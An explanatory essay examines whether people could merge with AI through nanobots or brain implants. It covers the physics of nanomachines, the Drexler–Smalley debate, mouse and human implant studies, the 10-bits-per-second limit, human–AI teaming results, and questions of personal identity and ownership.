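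The Reynolds number measures how important inertia is compared with viscosity, the resistance of a fluid to flowing:

Reynolds number = density × speed × size ÷ viscosity

The Reynolds number, which compares the effects of inertia and viscosity in a fluid, is about a billion for a submarine and about a hundred-thousandth for a device one micrometre across swimming through water at ten micrometres per second. If the device's motor stopped, it would coast for less than the width of an atom. It would therefore need power for every movement, and a propeller designed for a ship would work poorly at that scale.

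Brownian motion is the constant jostling of small objects by the molecules around them. It would move a one-micrometre sphere by about the sphere's own width every second. The flow of blood is much faster than this, so the jostling matters less for the device as a whole than for the parts inside it. A part shakes by a typical distance of

√(k × T ÷ stiffness)

where k and T are Boltzmann's constant and the absolute temperature, as in the Landauer limit, and the stiffness is the force needed to push the part a given distance out of place. At body temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by 0.02 nanometres, about a tenth of the width of an atom. If it is a hundred times softer, it shakes by a whole atom's width, and a gear with teeth a few atoms wide would no longer mesh reliably.

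Surface forces are also very strong at this scale. Jones expected a nanosubmarine to stick to the first surface it touched, and its moving parts to stick to one another. Evolution has adapted living cells to these conditions. Their machines are soft, change shape instead of turning gears, and use the jostling to bring molecules together. Jones did not think rigid nanomachines would break any law of physics, but he called this approach "the least likely to deliver results".

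He was criticising the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous and whose designs Freitas used for his rotors. Drexler replied in a letter that appeared on Jones's blog, Soft Machines, in *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*. He wrote that leaving out surface forces or thermal motion would be like leaving gravity out of aeronautics, and that his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed both. He also argued that well-designed molecular bearings could have far less friction than ordinary ones. Jones answered there that *Nanosystems* substantially underestimates friction and the energy that moving parts lose.

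Supporters of rigid nanomachines answered more specifically in 2008, after Jones repeated his criticism in *IEEE Spectrum*. Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* reprints their letter. They pointed out that researchers can already change how strongly proteins stick to a particle, that microscopic diamond particles are chemically inert, and that a nanobot's gears would run inside sealed housings, where nothing from the blood could jam them.

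Sealed housings are a good solution for gears and computers, but they don't help parts that must touch the blood to work, such as the respirocyte's sorting rotors, whose pockets are exposed to plasma on every turn. A nanobot in the brain would have the same problem with whatever part picks up signals from neurons.

### Whether anyone could build them

Freitas's design also requires a way to put billions of atoms in the right places. Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exact positions until they bonded. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, considered this impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which they argued about it.

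Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler that controls every atom in a reaction would need many "fingers" in a very small space. Since the fingers are made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky to let go of the atoms they were moving. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would move whole molecules, whose atoms hold one another in place. He cited enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) as proof that molecules can assemble things precisely without fingers.

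Smalley replied that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials of modern technology. He argued that if Drexler's machines worked without water, they would need a chemistry nobody had discovered. Drexler said his machines would be more like factories than cells, with conveyors bringing the molecules together and exact positioning preventing most unwanted reactions.

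In his last letter, Smalley compared using a robot arm to make molecules react to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He said the arm would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He expected the reactions that work reliably to be "a very, very short list".

Drexler's argument about fingers was stronger, since Smalley was attacking a machine that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's point about the list is harder to dismiss, because it needs to be tested by experiment and Drexler answered it with calculations. The list is not empty, since microscopes with very fine tips can pick up and replace single atoms on some surfaces. But moving atoms one by one on a flat crystal is still far from building a three-dimensional machine with 18 billion of them.

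Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to cure disease and clean up the environment by the 2020s. In 2005 he expected the full technology in about 2025. Twenty years later, Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, by Jones, finds the technology largely unrealised. In 2005 Jones had listed six problems for its supporters to work on, and he has seen little progress on them. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* repeats some of them. One was to simulate the proposed gears and shafts with realistic thermal noise to find out whether they would keep their shape.

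Some supporters blame hostile scientists for the delay. Jones replies that an American quarrel could not have stopped researchers in China, and that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a scientist's career. He also doubts that advanced AI will make the idea work. AI might help if the obstacles were only practical, but it would not fix a design suited to the wrong kind of physics. This seems too pessimistic in one respect, because an AI system good at nanotechnology could abandon Drexler's designs and look for softer ones.

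### What a device in the brain has to solve

A respirocyte would only have to stay in the blood and handle gases. Kurzweil's nanobots would also have to exchange signals with neurons, which adds several requirements:

- Entry. The cells that line the brain's blood vessels fit together so tightly that very little can pass between them. This blood–brain barrier keeps out most drugs, let alone robots. A nanobot could stay inside the capillaries, but some are only 4 micrometres wide, and a device that got stuck would cut off the blood behind it.
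- Power. A battery the size of a cell would run down quickly. The device has to take energy from glucose in the blood or receive it from outside as light, ultrasound or a magnetic field.
- Heat. The international safety standard for powered implants generally allows their surface to become no more than 2 degrees Celsius warmer than the body.
- Communication. The device has to pick up or produce electrical signals next to a neuron and exchange information with equipment outside the head. Radio waves that pass easily through tissue are thousands of times longer than a cell, so an antenna that small works very badly.
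- Immune reaction. The brain's own immune and support cells gather around a foreign object and can form a scar that separates it from the neurons.
- Removal. Doctors need a way to get broken or outdated devices out. Freitas would have his respirocytes adjust their weight so that a centrifuge could separate them from the blood, but this would not work for devices lodged in brain tissue.

### Light-powered devices in the mouse brain

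In November 2025, a team led by Deblina Sarkar at MIT reported the closest thing so far to Kurzweil's route through the bloodstream. Yadav, Lee and colleagues (2025) call the method Circulatronics in *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*. They made the devices with ordinary chip-making techniques, which avoids the dispute about molecular assemblers, and used living cells to carry them.

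Each device is essentially a solar cell, a disc 10 micrometres across and about 0.2 micrometres thick, with a light-absorbing plastic between two electrodes. When near-infrared light shines through the skull, the disc produces a small voltage that can make a nearby neuron fire. The disc is much smaller than the Penn and Michigan robot. It is also far simpler, because it has no processor, memory or sensor.

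Yadav and colleagues attached the discs to monocytes, immune cells that leave the blood and crawl into inflamed tissue. To give the cells a target, they inflamed the ventrolateral thalamic nucleus, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement, by injecting it with a bacterial substance. Six hours later they injected two million of the cell–disc hybrids into the bloodstream, and three days after that they examined the brains.

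About 14,000 discs, or 0.7 percent of those injected, reached the brain. The researchers found practically none there when they injected discs without cells, or when they injected the hybrids into mice without the inflammation. The monocytes were evidently carrying the discs, and only to inflamed tissue.

To see whether the discs stimulated neurons, the researchers shone pulses of light at the heads of some mice for 20 minutes and then counted cells containing c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active.

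| What the mice received | Light | Active cells per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|
| Discs on monocytes | on | 318 |
| Discs on monocytes | off | 108 |
| Monocytes alone | on | 76 |
| Monocytes alone | off | 73 |

Only the combination of discs and light produced a large effect. Electrical recordings supported this result, although just 14 of the 64 recorded neurons became significantly more active.

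Yadav and colleagues give the precision of the stimulation as 30 micrometres, while MIT News' *New therapeutic brain implants could defy the need for surgery* puts it at "several microns". The figure describes how sharply the activity fell off at the edge of the inflamed region. The researchers could not choose a neuron within that region, because the light reached all fourteen thousand discs at once, so the discs provided only one channel of information. They have made a second type of disc that responds to a different colour, which could add a second channel by letting them control two groups separately.

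That channel is also slow. In a dish, neurons fired about 174 milliseconds after the light pulse ended, whereas neurons in the brain pass signals in a few milliseconds. The delay hardly matters for treating a disease with steady stimulation, but it would be a serious problem for a device that had to take part in a person's thinking.

Power would limit more ambitious versions. A disc produced about 0.48 nanowatts behind a whole mouse brain and skull, 6.5 millimetres thick. The computer in the Penn and Michigan robot needs about 150 times as much. A human brain is far thicker, and light weakens steeply as it passes through tissue. Yadav and colleagues suggest that later devices could include sensors and tiny transistors powered in the same way, but they have not built them.

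The safety results are encouraging for a first experiment. The mice behaved normally and had normal blood tests, and discs injected directly into the brain caused no more immune reaction than salt water. The test groups were small, some with only three mice. Judging by their fluorescence, the hybrids had cleared from the body after ten days, while discs injected without cells stayed in the brain for at least six months. Nobody has yet shown how to keep the devices in place for as long as a patient needs them and then remove them. Yadav and colleagues propose discs that separate from their cells on arrival and later dissolve.

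The method's largest limitation for Kurzweil's purposes is that it has worked only in inflamed brains. That suits patients with multiple sclerosis, strokes or brain tumours, but a healthy person who wanted a connection to the cloud would have no inflammation to attract the cells, and causing it deliberately would be unwise. Sarkar's team hopes to use other types of cell that travel to other places.

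The number of devices would also have to rise greatly. At the rate achieved in mice, placing one disc at each of Kurzweil's 300 million neocortical modules would require injecting 43 billion hybrids, but a person's blood contains only a few billion monocytes.

Sarkar's start-up, Cahira Technologies, hopes to begin clinical trials by late 2028. The US National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the work, still described it as in its early stages in the NIH Common Fund's *Harnessing Immune Cells to Deliver Brain Implants Without Surgery*, last reviewed in July 2026.

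### Subsense's nanoparticles

Subsense, the company Kurzweil advises, describes a system that combines engineered nanoparticles, external hardware, software that models how the particles move through the brain, and AI. The particles would replace permanently implanted electrodes.

A nanoparticle can convert one kind of signal into another even though it contains no circuits. Some materials turn a magnetic field into an electric one, so a magnet outside the head can stimulate neurons next to the particles. Recording from neurons is harder because the electrical signal of a single neuron fades within a fraction of a millimetre. A particle has to convert that signal into something a detector can pick up through the skull, such as a change in reflected light.

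Subsense's approach, which is still preclinical, avoids several of the problems a nanobot would face, since its particles need no motor, battery or computer. But their simplicity also means that the external equipment has to distinguish the signals from a vast number of nearly identical particles. If it can't, adding particles will strengthen the signal without adding information.

### What implants have done in people

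The devices that already connect human brains to computers are far larger than nanoparticles, and surgeons have to put them in place. But they have given people with paralysis abilities that no nanoparticle has come close to providing.

| Developer | People | Electrodes | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 21 by January 2026 | 1,024 | Threads in the brain | Control of a computer cursor at about 8 bits per second |
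| Synchron | 10 in its first two trials | 16 | Inside a vein next to the brain | Simple commands such as clicks |
| Paradromics | 1 in May 2025, for less than 20 minutes | 421 | In the brain | Recorded signals during epilepsy surgery |
| University of California, Davis | 1 | 256 | In the brain | Speech as text at 56 words per minute |
| University of California, San Francisco | 1 | 253 | On the surface of the brain | Synthetic speech at about 47 words per minute |

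Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, uses a robot to sew its threads into the part of the brain that controls movement. The first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. Within weeks about 85 percent of the threads had slipped out of place, and he had less control over the cursor until engineers changed the software. He then reached about 8 bits per second, a measure of how quickly and accurately a person selects targets on a screen. Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse.

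Doctors can implant Synchron's device without opening the skull, by pushing a mesh tube through a vein in the neck until it rests beside the same part of the brain. In the company's US trial, none of the six patients died or suffered permanent disability because of the device during the first year. The surgery is safer, but the device has so far provided much less information, because the tube has only 16 electrodes and, as Yadav and colleagues point out, devices in blood vessels can't reach most regions of the brain.

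Paradromics received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration in November 2025 for a longer trial of speech restoration, beginning with two people. Academic researchers had already made a lot of progress. At the University of California, Davis, a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, tries to speak, and a computer turns his brain signals into text. In 2024 the team reported that 97.5 percent of the words were correct, at about 32 words per minute. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56 words per minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. In formal tests late in this period, more than 99 percent of the words were correct.

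Part of this accuracy comes from a language model that corrects unlikely words. In 2025, the same team turned his signals directly into a voice with a delay of about a fortieth of a second, which left no time for such corrections. Listeners understood a little under 60 percent of the words. Also in 2025, Stanford researchers decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent of words correct. Their system used a language model too, but its error rate was still much higher than for attempted speech.

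The longest safety record comes from BrainGate, a group of academic trials that began in 2004. Its researchers counted 68 harmful events related to the devices, six of them serious, among 14 people who had lived with implants for a total of 12,203 days. The most common was irritated skin around the connector that passed through the scalp. No one had an infection inside the skull, and no device caused a death or lasting disability. One participant in another trial has had working implants since 2015. The risk seems acceptable for people who can't move or speak, but a healthy person has far less to gain from the same operation.

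All these systems mainly read from the brain, whereas Kurzweil's plan also requires computers to write to it. In January 2025, researchers reported that patterns of stimulation had let two people with paralysis feel edges and movement as if on their own fingers. Implants have also let blind volunteers see spots of light and combine them into simple shapes and letters. Nobody has used an implant to deliver a sentence, a memory or an idea.

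### From a thousand electrodes to 86 billion neurons

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Giving every neuron its own electrode would take about 26 doublings. In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found from recordings going back to the 1950s that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. At that pace, reaching every neuron would take about 195 years. To finish by 2045, engineers would have to double the number of electrodes about every nine months.

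The number of electrodes implanted in people has grown slightly faster than Stevenson and Kording's trend. The first BrainGate participant received 96 working electrodes in 2004 and Neuralink's first patient received 1,024 in 2024, a doubling every 5.9 years. In 2025, Neuralink presented a plan to reach more than 25,000 electrodes per implant in 2028. That would mean a doubling about every ten months, close to the pace Kurzweil needs, but it is a company's target, and the pace would have to continue for another 17 years.

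The starting number is also debatable. In 2024, surgeons in New York briefly placed 4,096 electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain, and starting from that number would save two doublings. But surface electrodes mostly pick up the combined activity of many neurons, while an electrode inside the brain may pick up several individual neurons or none. By 2021, researchers had used a microscope to record about a million neurons at once in mice. The method requires a window in the skull and neurons genetically altered to glow when active, so doctors can't simply use it in people, but it shows that electrodes are not the only way to increase the count.

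Full coverage may be unnecessary. The Davis team could decode speech from 256 electrodes because neurons in the same region do related things, so a sample reveals much of what the rest are doing. The brain's own connections are also selective. About 200 million nerve fibres link its two halves, or one for every 430 neurons, and each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million fibres. The table shows what different targets would require, starting from 1,024 electrodes in 2026.

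| Target | Doublings | Years at 7.4 years per doubling | Years at 5.9 years per doubling | Doubling time needed to finish by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (the fibres from one eye) | 9.9 | 73 | 59 | 23 months |
| 300 million (Kurzweil's modules) | 18.2 | 134 | 107 | 13 months |
| 86 billion (every neuron) | 26.3 | 195 | 155 | 9 months |

Even the lowest target would take until the 2080s to reach at the faster of the two past rates. But reaching it by 2045 no longer requires an extraordinary pace, since it would take a doubling every 23 months, which is about as fast as Moore's law.

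Limited space in the brain is another reason to aim for fewer nanobots. If Kurzweil's nanobots were the size of red blood cells and stayed in the capillaries, one for every neuron would take up about 8 cubic centimetres. The brain's blood vessels hold only about 55 cubic centimetres, and the capillaries less than half of that, so the nanobots would fill roughly a third of the capillary space that blood needs to flow through. Three hundred million nanobots would take up less than a thirtieth of a cubic centimetre.

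The fewer connections there are, the more their placement matters. Engineers who decode speech know which part of the brain to record from, and they can check the result against the words a person was trying to say. Nobody has a map of the higher modules in Kurzweil's account, such as those for humour. Neurons are also connected differently in each brain, so each person's devices would have to learn which neurons to use.

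## Whether a connected person would become more intelligent and remain the same person

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and a person's neocortex could exchange signals with a data centre. That person could use enormous computing power, but so can anyone with a phone and an account with an AI company. Merging would offer more only if a connected person thought better than someone who uses the same machine through a screen. They would also have to remain the same person to benefit.

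### Why Kurzweil and Musk want a faster connection

In a talk published by the website Edge in 2001, Kurzweil said that there were far more books and websites than he had time to read, and that "I find my bandwidth limiting". Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry per second. Elon Musk gives a similar reason for founding Neuralink. He says people "have a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that a faster link would let them live in symbiosis with AI.

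Musk wants the link to move information in and out of the head faster, while Kurzweil wants some of the thinking to happen in machines. Kurzweil told Edge that he meant machine intelligence in billions of places in the brain, giving it a million times as many connections, rather than "one thin pipe" between a brain and a computer. He regards biological intelligence as fixed, so a faster channel alone would not be enough for him.

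Bostrom considers brain–computer interfaces an unlikely route to superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to this part of his book, his reasons are that implants carry serious health risks, the eyes and ears are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that the human retina sends the brain roughly ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting this data. Bostrom argues that more data would not help people think faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it. Since those parts make up most of the brain, the engineers would in effect be building an artificial mind.

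Kurzweil also expects people to download knowledge, such as a command of French, as computers already can. Bostrom doubts that a cable would make this possible, because brains have no common format for storing knowledge. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds a further difficulty with physical skills, which is that a pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write purely factual knowledge into a brain.

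### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The estimate of a typist's information rate counts only differences that matter to the task, so striking a key harder adds nothing because the text stays the same. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives a rate of about 10 bits per second.

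Slow fingers don't explain the result. In one contest, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds and took a little over seven to solve it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. If his hands had been the main limit, he would have needed far less time to study the cube than to solve it.

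| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, average of 17 languages | 39 |

The figure for speech is high partly because it takes less account of how predictable language is. Calculated the same way as the figure for typing, the rate for a person speaking English at 160 words a minute is only 13 bits per second. Even the highest figures are tiny compared with the 1.6 billion bits per second that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

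Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. Neuralink's first patient has already reached about 8 bits per second when controlling a cursor.

### Objections to the figure

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person handles. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to walk or recover from a stumble would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight", and those are the tasks that matter for a merger meant to improve thinking.

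The limit may also vary with effort. Earlier researchers had concluded that people process information at a constant rate, but had mostly studied simple choices. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) studied tasks in which people use what they see to guide continuous movements, and found that the rate rose with the difficulty of the task. This is a good reason not to treat 10 bits per second as fixed, but Musk's plan needs the rate to rise many times over.

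Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes brain implants, accepts a limit of 10 to 50 bits per second but still defends high-capacity devices. *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes a game in which a player throws a basketball left when a screen shows a cat and right when it shows a dog. Each decision amounts to one bit, but a player who only told a robot which way to throw would miss most of the fun. Angle's company would profit from such devices, but he is right that people value experience as well as decisions. His argument supports restoring a blind person's sight, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone would become more intelligent.

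He also warns that a crude device may not be enough. A speed camera needs a detailed image to read a number plate, even though the plate contains only a few characters. Similarly, an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to detect one simple decision.

Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so a faster stream of thought might exist inside the head, though nobody has measured one. Even if it exists, a computer would have to know which thoughts the person wanted to express, because people think of words and reject them, and prepare movements and then stop. Software can save time by predicting what someone means, but if it speaks for them, they need a chance to approve or reject what it says.

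Having many thoughts at once would be another way around the limit. Meister told Scientific American that a thousand parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits per second, would remove much of the mystery. He added that almost nothing is known about why people can't have them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told the magazine that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get past the limit.

A person can be highly intelligent and still communicate at a low bit rate. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so naming one takes about five bits, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. A person with better ideas could achieve far more without sending or receiving information any faster. This supports Kurzweil's case more than Musk's, because Kurzweil wants to improve the thinking itself. But a player who gets better moves from a chess program on a phone has not become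 better at chess.

### How much a slow brain holds back a fast machine

If a connected person still does part of the thinking with neurons, that part limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a fraction *h* of the time a task takes today goes on steps that must stay in the brain, and the artificial part does everything else *s* times as fast. If the steps follow one another, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

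1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

However large *s* becomes, the result never exceeds 1/*h*.

| Share of the time that must stay in the brain | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest is 1,000 times as fast | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| One millionth | 10 | 999 | 1 million |

If Kurzweil's million-fold expansion of intelligence meant a million-fold gain in speed, the brain's share of the work would have to fall below a millionth. The neurons could take at most seven seconds of a 2,000-hour working year.

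The brain and the machine could also work at the same time. A person might give instructions to a thousand AI systems and check the results, much as a manager gets more done by hiring staff. But the checking soon takes up all the person's time. Xie and Alanwar give a typical reading speed of 238 words a minute, so a million words would take 70 hours to read. If the systems wrote that much every day, the person would have to leave most of it unread. People can avoid this limit by delegating, but then they decide less of what happens.

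The formula measures speed, not the quality of the result. A brain that took 5 percent of the time might be worth waiting for if it improved the machine's answers. Experiments with people and AI systems give some idea of whether it would.

### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

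| People with AI, compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| People alone, in tasks where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI alone, in tasks where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but when the AI was already better than the person, adding the person made the result worse. In one study, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent, and the two together with 69 percent. When the same researchers tested bird identification, people scored 81 percent alone, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems studied.

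These experiments used AI from before mid-2023, and in most of them people chose from a fixed list of answers. In tasks such as writing or making images, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, although the difference could be due to chance. The analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone.

The participants may not have had much chance to learn, either. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Without this feedback, teams tended to do worse than the better partner alone (−0.17), and with it they tended to do slightly better (+0.12). The gap was wider where the AI explained its answers, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.3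 with it. None of the experiments directly compared participants who were given feedback with participants who weren't, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

A brain implant could deliver the AI's advice sooner, but the people in these experiments had more trouble knowing when to follow the advice than finding time to use it. Kurzweil imagines that answers would occur to a connected person. That might stop people from overruling a machine that performs better than they do, in which case they would do as well as the machine but no better. It could also make bad advice harder to notice, because the advice would feel like their own idea.

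### Whether a phone is already part of the mind

The experiments treat the person and the AI as two partners, but Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Andy Clark argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can become part of its user's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, remembers it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so we should say he knew the address before he looked.

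They counted only tools like Otto's notebook, which he always has with him, can consult easily and trusts without checking. Many people use the contacts and calendars on their phones in this way, so on this view Kurzweil is right that a phone can be part of its owner's mind. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can affect a mind constantly without being part of it. Clark answers that the skull is an arbitrary place to draw the line if something outside it plays the same role as something inside.

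If Clark is right, people don't need implants to merge with computers. But Otto's notebook contains only things he once believed and wrote down, whereas a modern AI system gives its user new claims, some of them false. A user who checks these claims is treating the system as an adviser, but never checking them carries the risk that the experiments revealed. The extended-mind view also doesn't settle how much the person has gained, since Otto can find the museum with his notebook but his own memory has not improved.

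### Whether the same person would survive

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes himself as a pattern that persists while its matter changes, like the shape water takes as it flows around rocks in a stream. The body constantly replaces its molecules, and nobody thinks this kills the person. So he expects to survive if machines carry on the pattern.

Kurzweil recognises the main difficulty. If someone secretly scanned his brain and built a perfect copy, he would not agree to let them destroy the original. The copy would have his pattern, but he would still be there, so the copy would be someone else. He therefore prefers to replace the brain a little at a time, although he finds it puzzling that both methods could end with the same machine.

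Chalmers develops the gradual version in *The Singularity*. Suppose doctors replace one percent of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the neurons did. After 100 months, nothing biological remains in his brain. The man after one month is surely the same person as before, and each later step is just as small. If he survives every step, he survives the whole process.

Arguments of this form can go wrong because many small changes may add up to a large one, as when someone removes a heap of sand one grain at a time. Chalmers replies that the man would stay conscious throughout, with one experience leading to the next. He argues that it would be strange for the man's consciousness to vanish when doctors replaced a single neuron, or to fade while the man, with an otherwise sound mind, went on insisting that everything looked as bright as ever. Chalmers concludes that consciousness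 would probably remain, and he considers gradual replacement the safest way to upload a mind.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider disputes Kurzweil's view that having the same pattern is enough to be the same person. Two machines could both have a person's pattern, but they couldn't both be that person. She also thinks the view gives little comfort to someone who wants to become far more intelligent, since enhancement changes the pattern. Kurzweil would have to say which changes a person can survive and which would replace them with someone else. Without an answer, someone who bought one enhancement after another might be committing suicide without knowing it. Schneider adds that we don't know whether computer chips can support consciousness. Kurzweil himself told Edge that no scientific test can settle whether a machine is conscious.

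One reply is that people already survive great changes. A woman of fifty has few of the beliefs, abilities and memories she had at five, yet most of us say she is the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is whether later experiences grow out of earlier memories, intentions and character, rather than strict identity. This can be true to a greater or lesser degree, so on his view a merged person's survival need not have a yes-or-no answer. But the speed of the change would still matter, and a million-fold expansion in about ten years would be far more abrupt than growing up.

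Chalmers's argument also covers a different case from Kurzweil's merger. In Chalmers's example, doctors replace each part with another that does the same job, whereas Kurzweil wants to add parts that do new jobs. Even if the man in the example survives, it doesn't follow that a person would survive becoming mostly machine.

In the early stages of Kurzweil's plan, it hardly matters whether a connected person remains the same person, because the brain stays in place and anyone who disliked the connection could switch it off and carry on as before. The danger grows as more of the person's memories and plans exist only in the cloud. Switching off would then remove much of who the person had become, so leaving the connection on might be the only way to survive.

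### Who would own the machines

A person who depends on the cloud also depends on the company that runs it. The philosopher Émile Torres raises this problem in an article for *The Nation*, *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), which asks who would own the computers that ran digital minds and who would be allowed to join. Torres argues that rich technology executives would keep the masses out.

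That prediction may be too confident. Phones were once a luxury, and companies now sell them to billions of people because it is profitable. The question about ownership is harder. Someone who stops paying for a phone contract loses a service, but a merged person who stopped paying could lose memories or the ability to follow a thought. A company could also change how its customers think by updating its software.

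Torres's other objection concerns uploading, in which the whole mind becomes software. Uploaded people could share memories so easily that the boundaries between them would blur, and Torres thinks they would be so unlike us that we should call them a new species, "digital posthumans". This objection applies less to someone who keeps a working brain and body. But people who all used the same artificial modules might also grow more alike, and it might become hard to say whose idea a new thought was.

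### Whether merger would keep people in step with machines

Torres's main example of a supporter is Sam Altman, who wrote in 2017 that people could either fade away after creating digital intelligence or "figure out what a successful merge looks like". For a merge to work, connected people would have to keep up with machines that are not slowed down by a brain.

The bottleneck formula suggests that a connected person would not keep up with unconnected machines unless the brain did almost none of the work. If 5 percent of the work had to stay in the brain and machines became a thousand times as fast, a connected person would be about 20 times as fast as today, and an unconnected machine would be about 50 times as fast as that person. To stay at even half the machine's speed, the person would have to reduce the brain's share of the work to about a thousandth. If machines then doubled in speed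 every year, that share would have to halve every year.

The people who gained most from merging would therefore be those who left the most to machines. Kurzweil can reply that the artificial part also belongs to the person, so its progress is theirs. That reply depends on his being right about personal identity, and the speed of the machines is not evidence that he is.

People might care more about having a say in what machines do than about matching their intelligence. In 2001, Kurzweil said that machines would seem like "transcendent servants" to anyone who stayed biological, meeting all of that person's needs with a tiny fraction of the machines' thinking. If machines remained servants, people could direct them at 10 bits per second, since saying no takes only one bit. If they did not, a faster connection would not make them obey, and it would give them a way into the brain.
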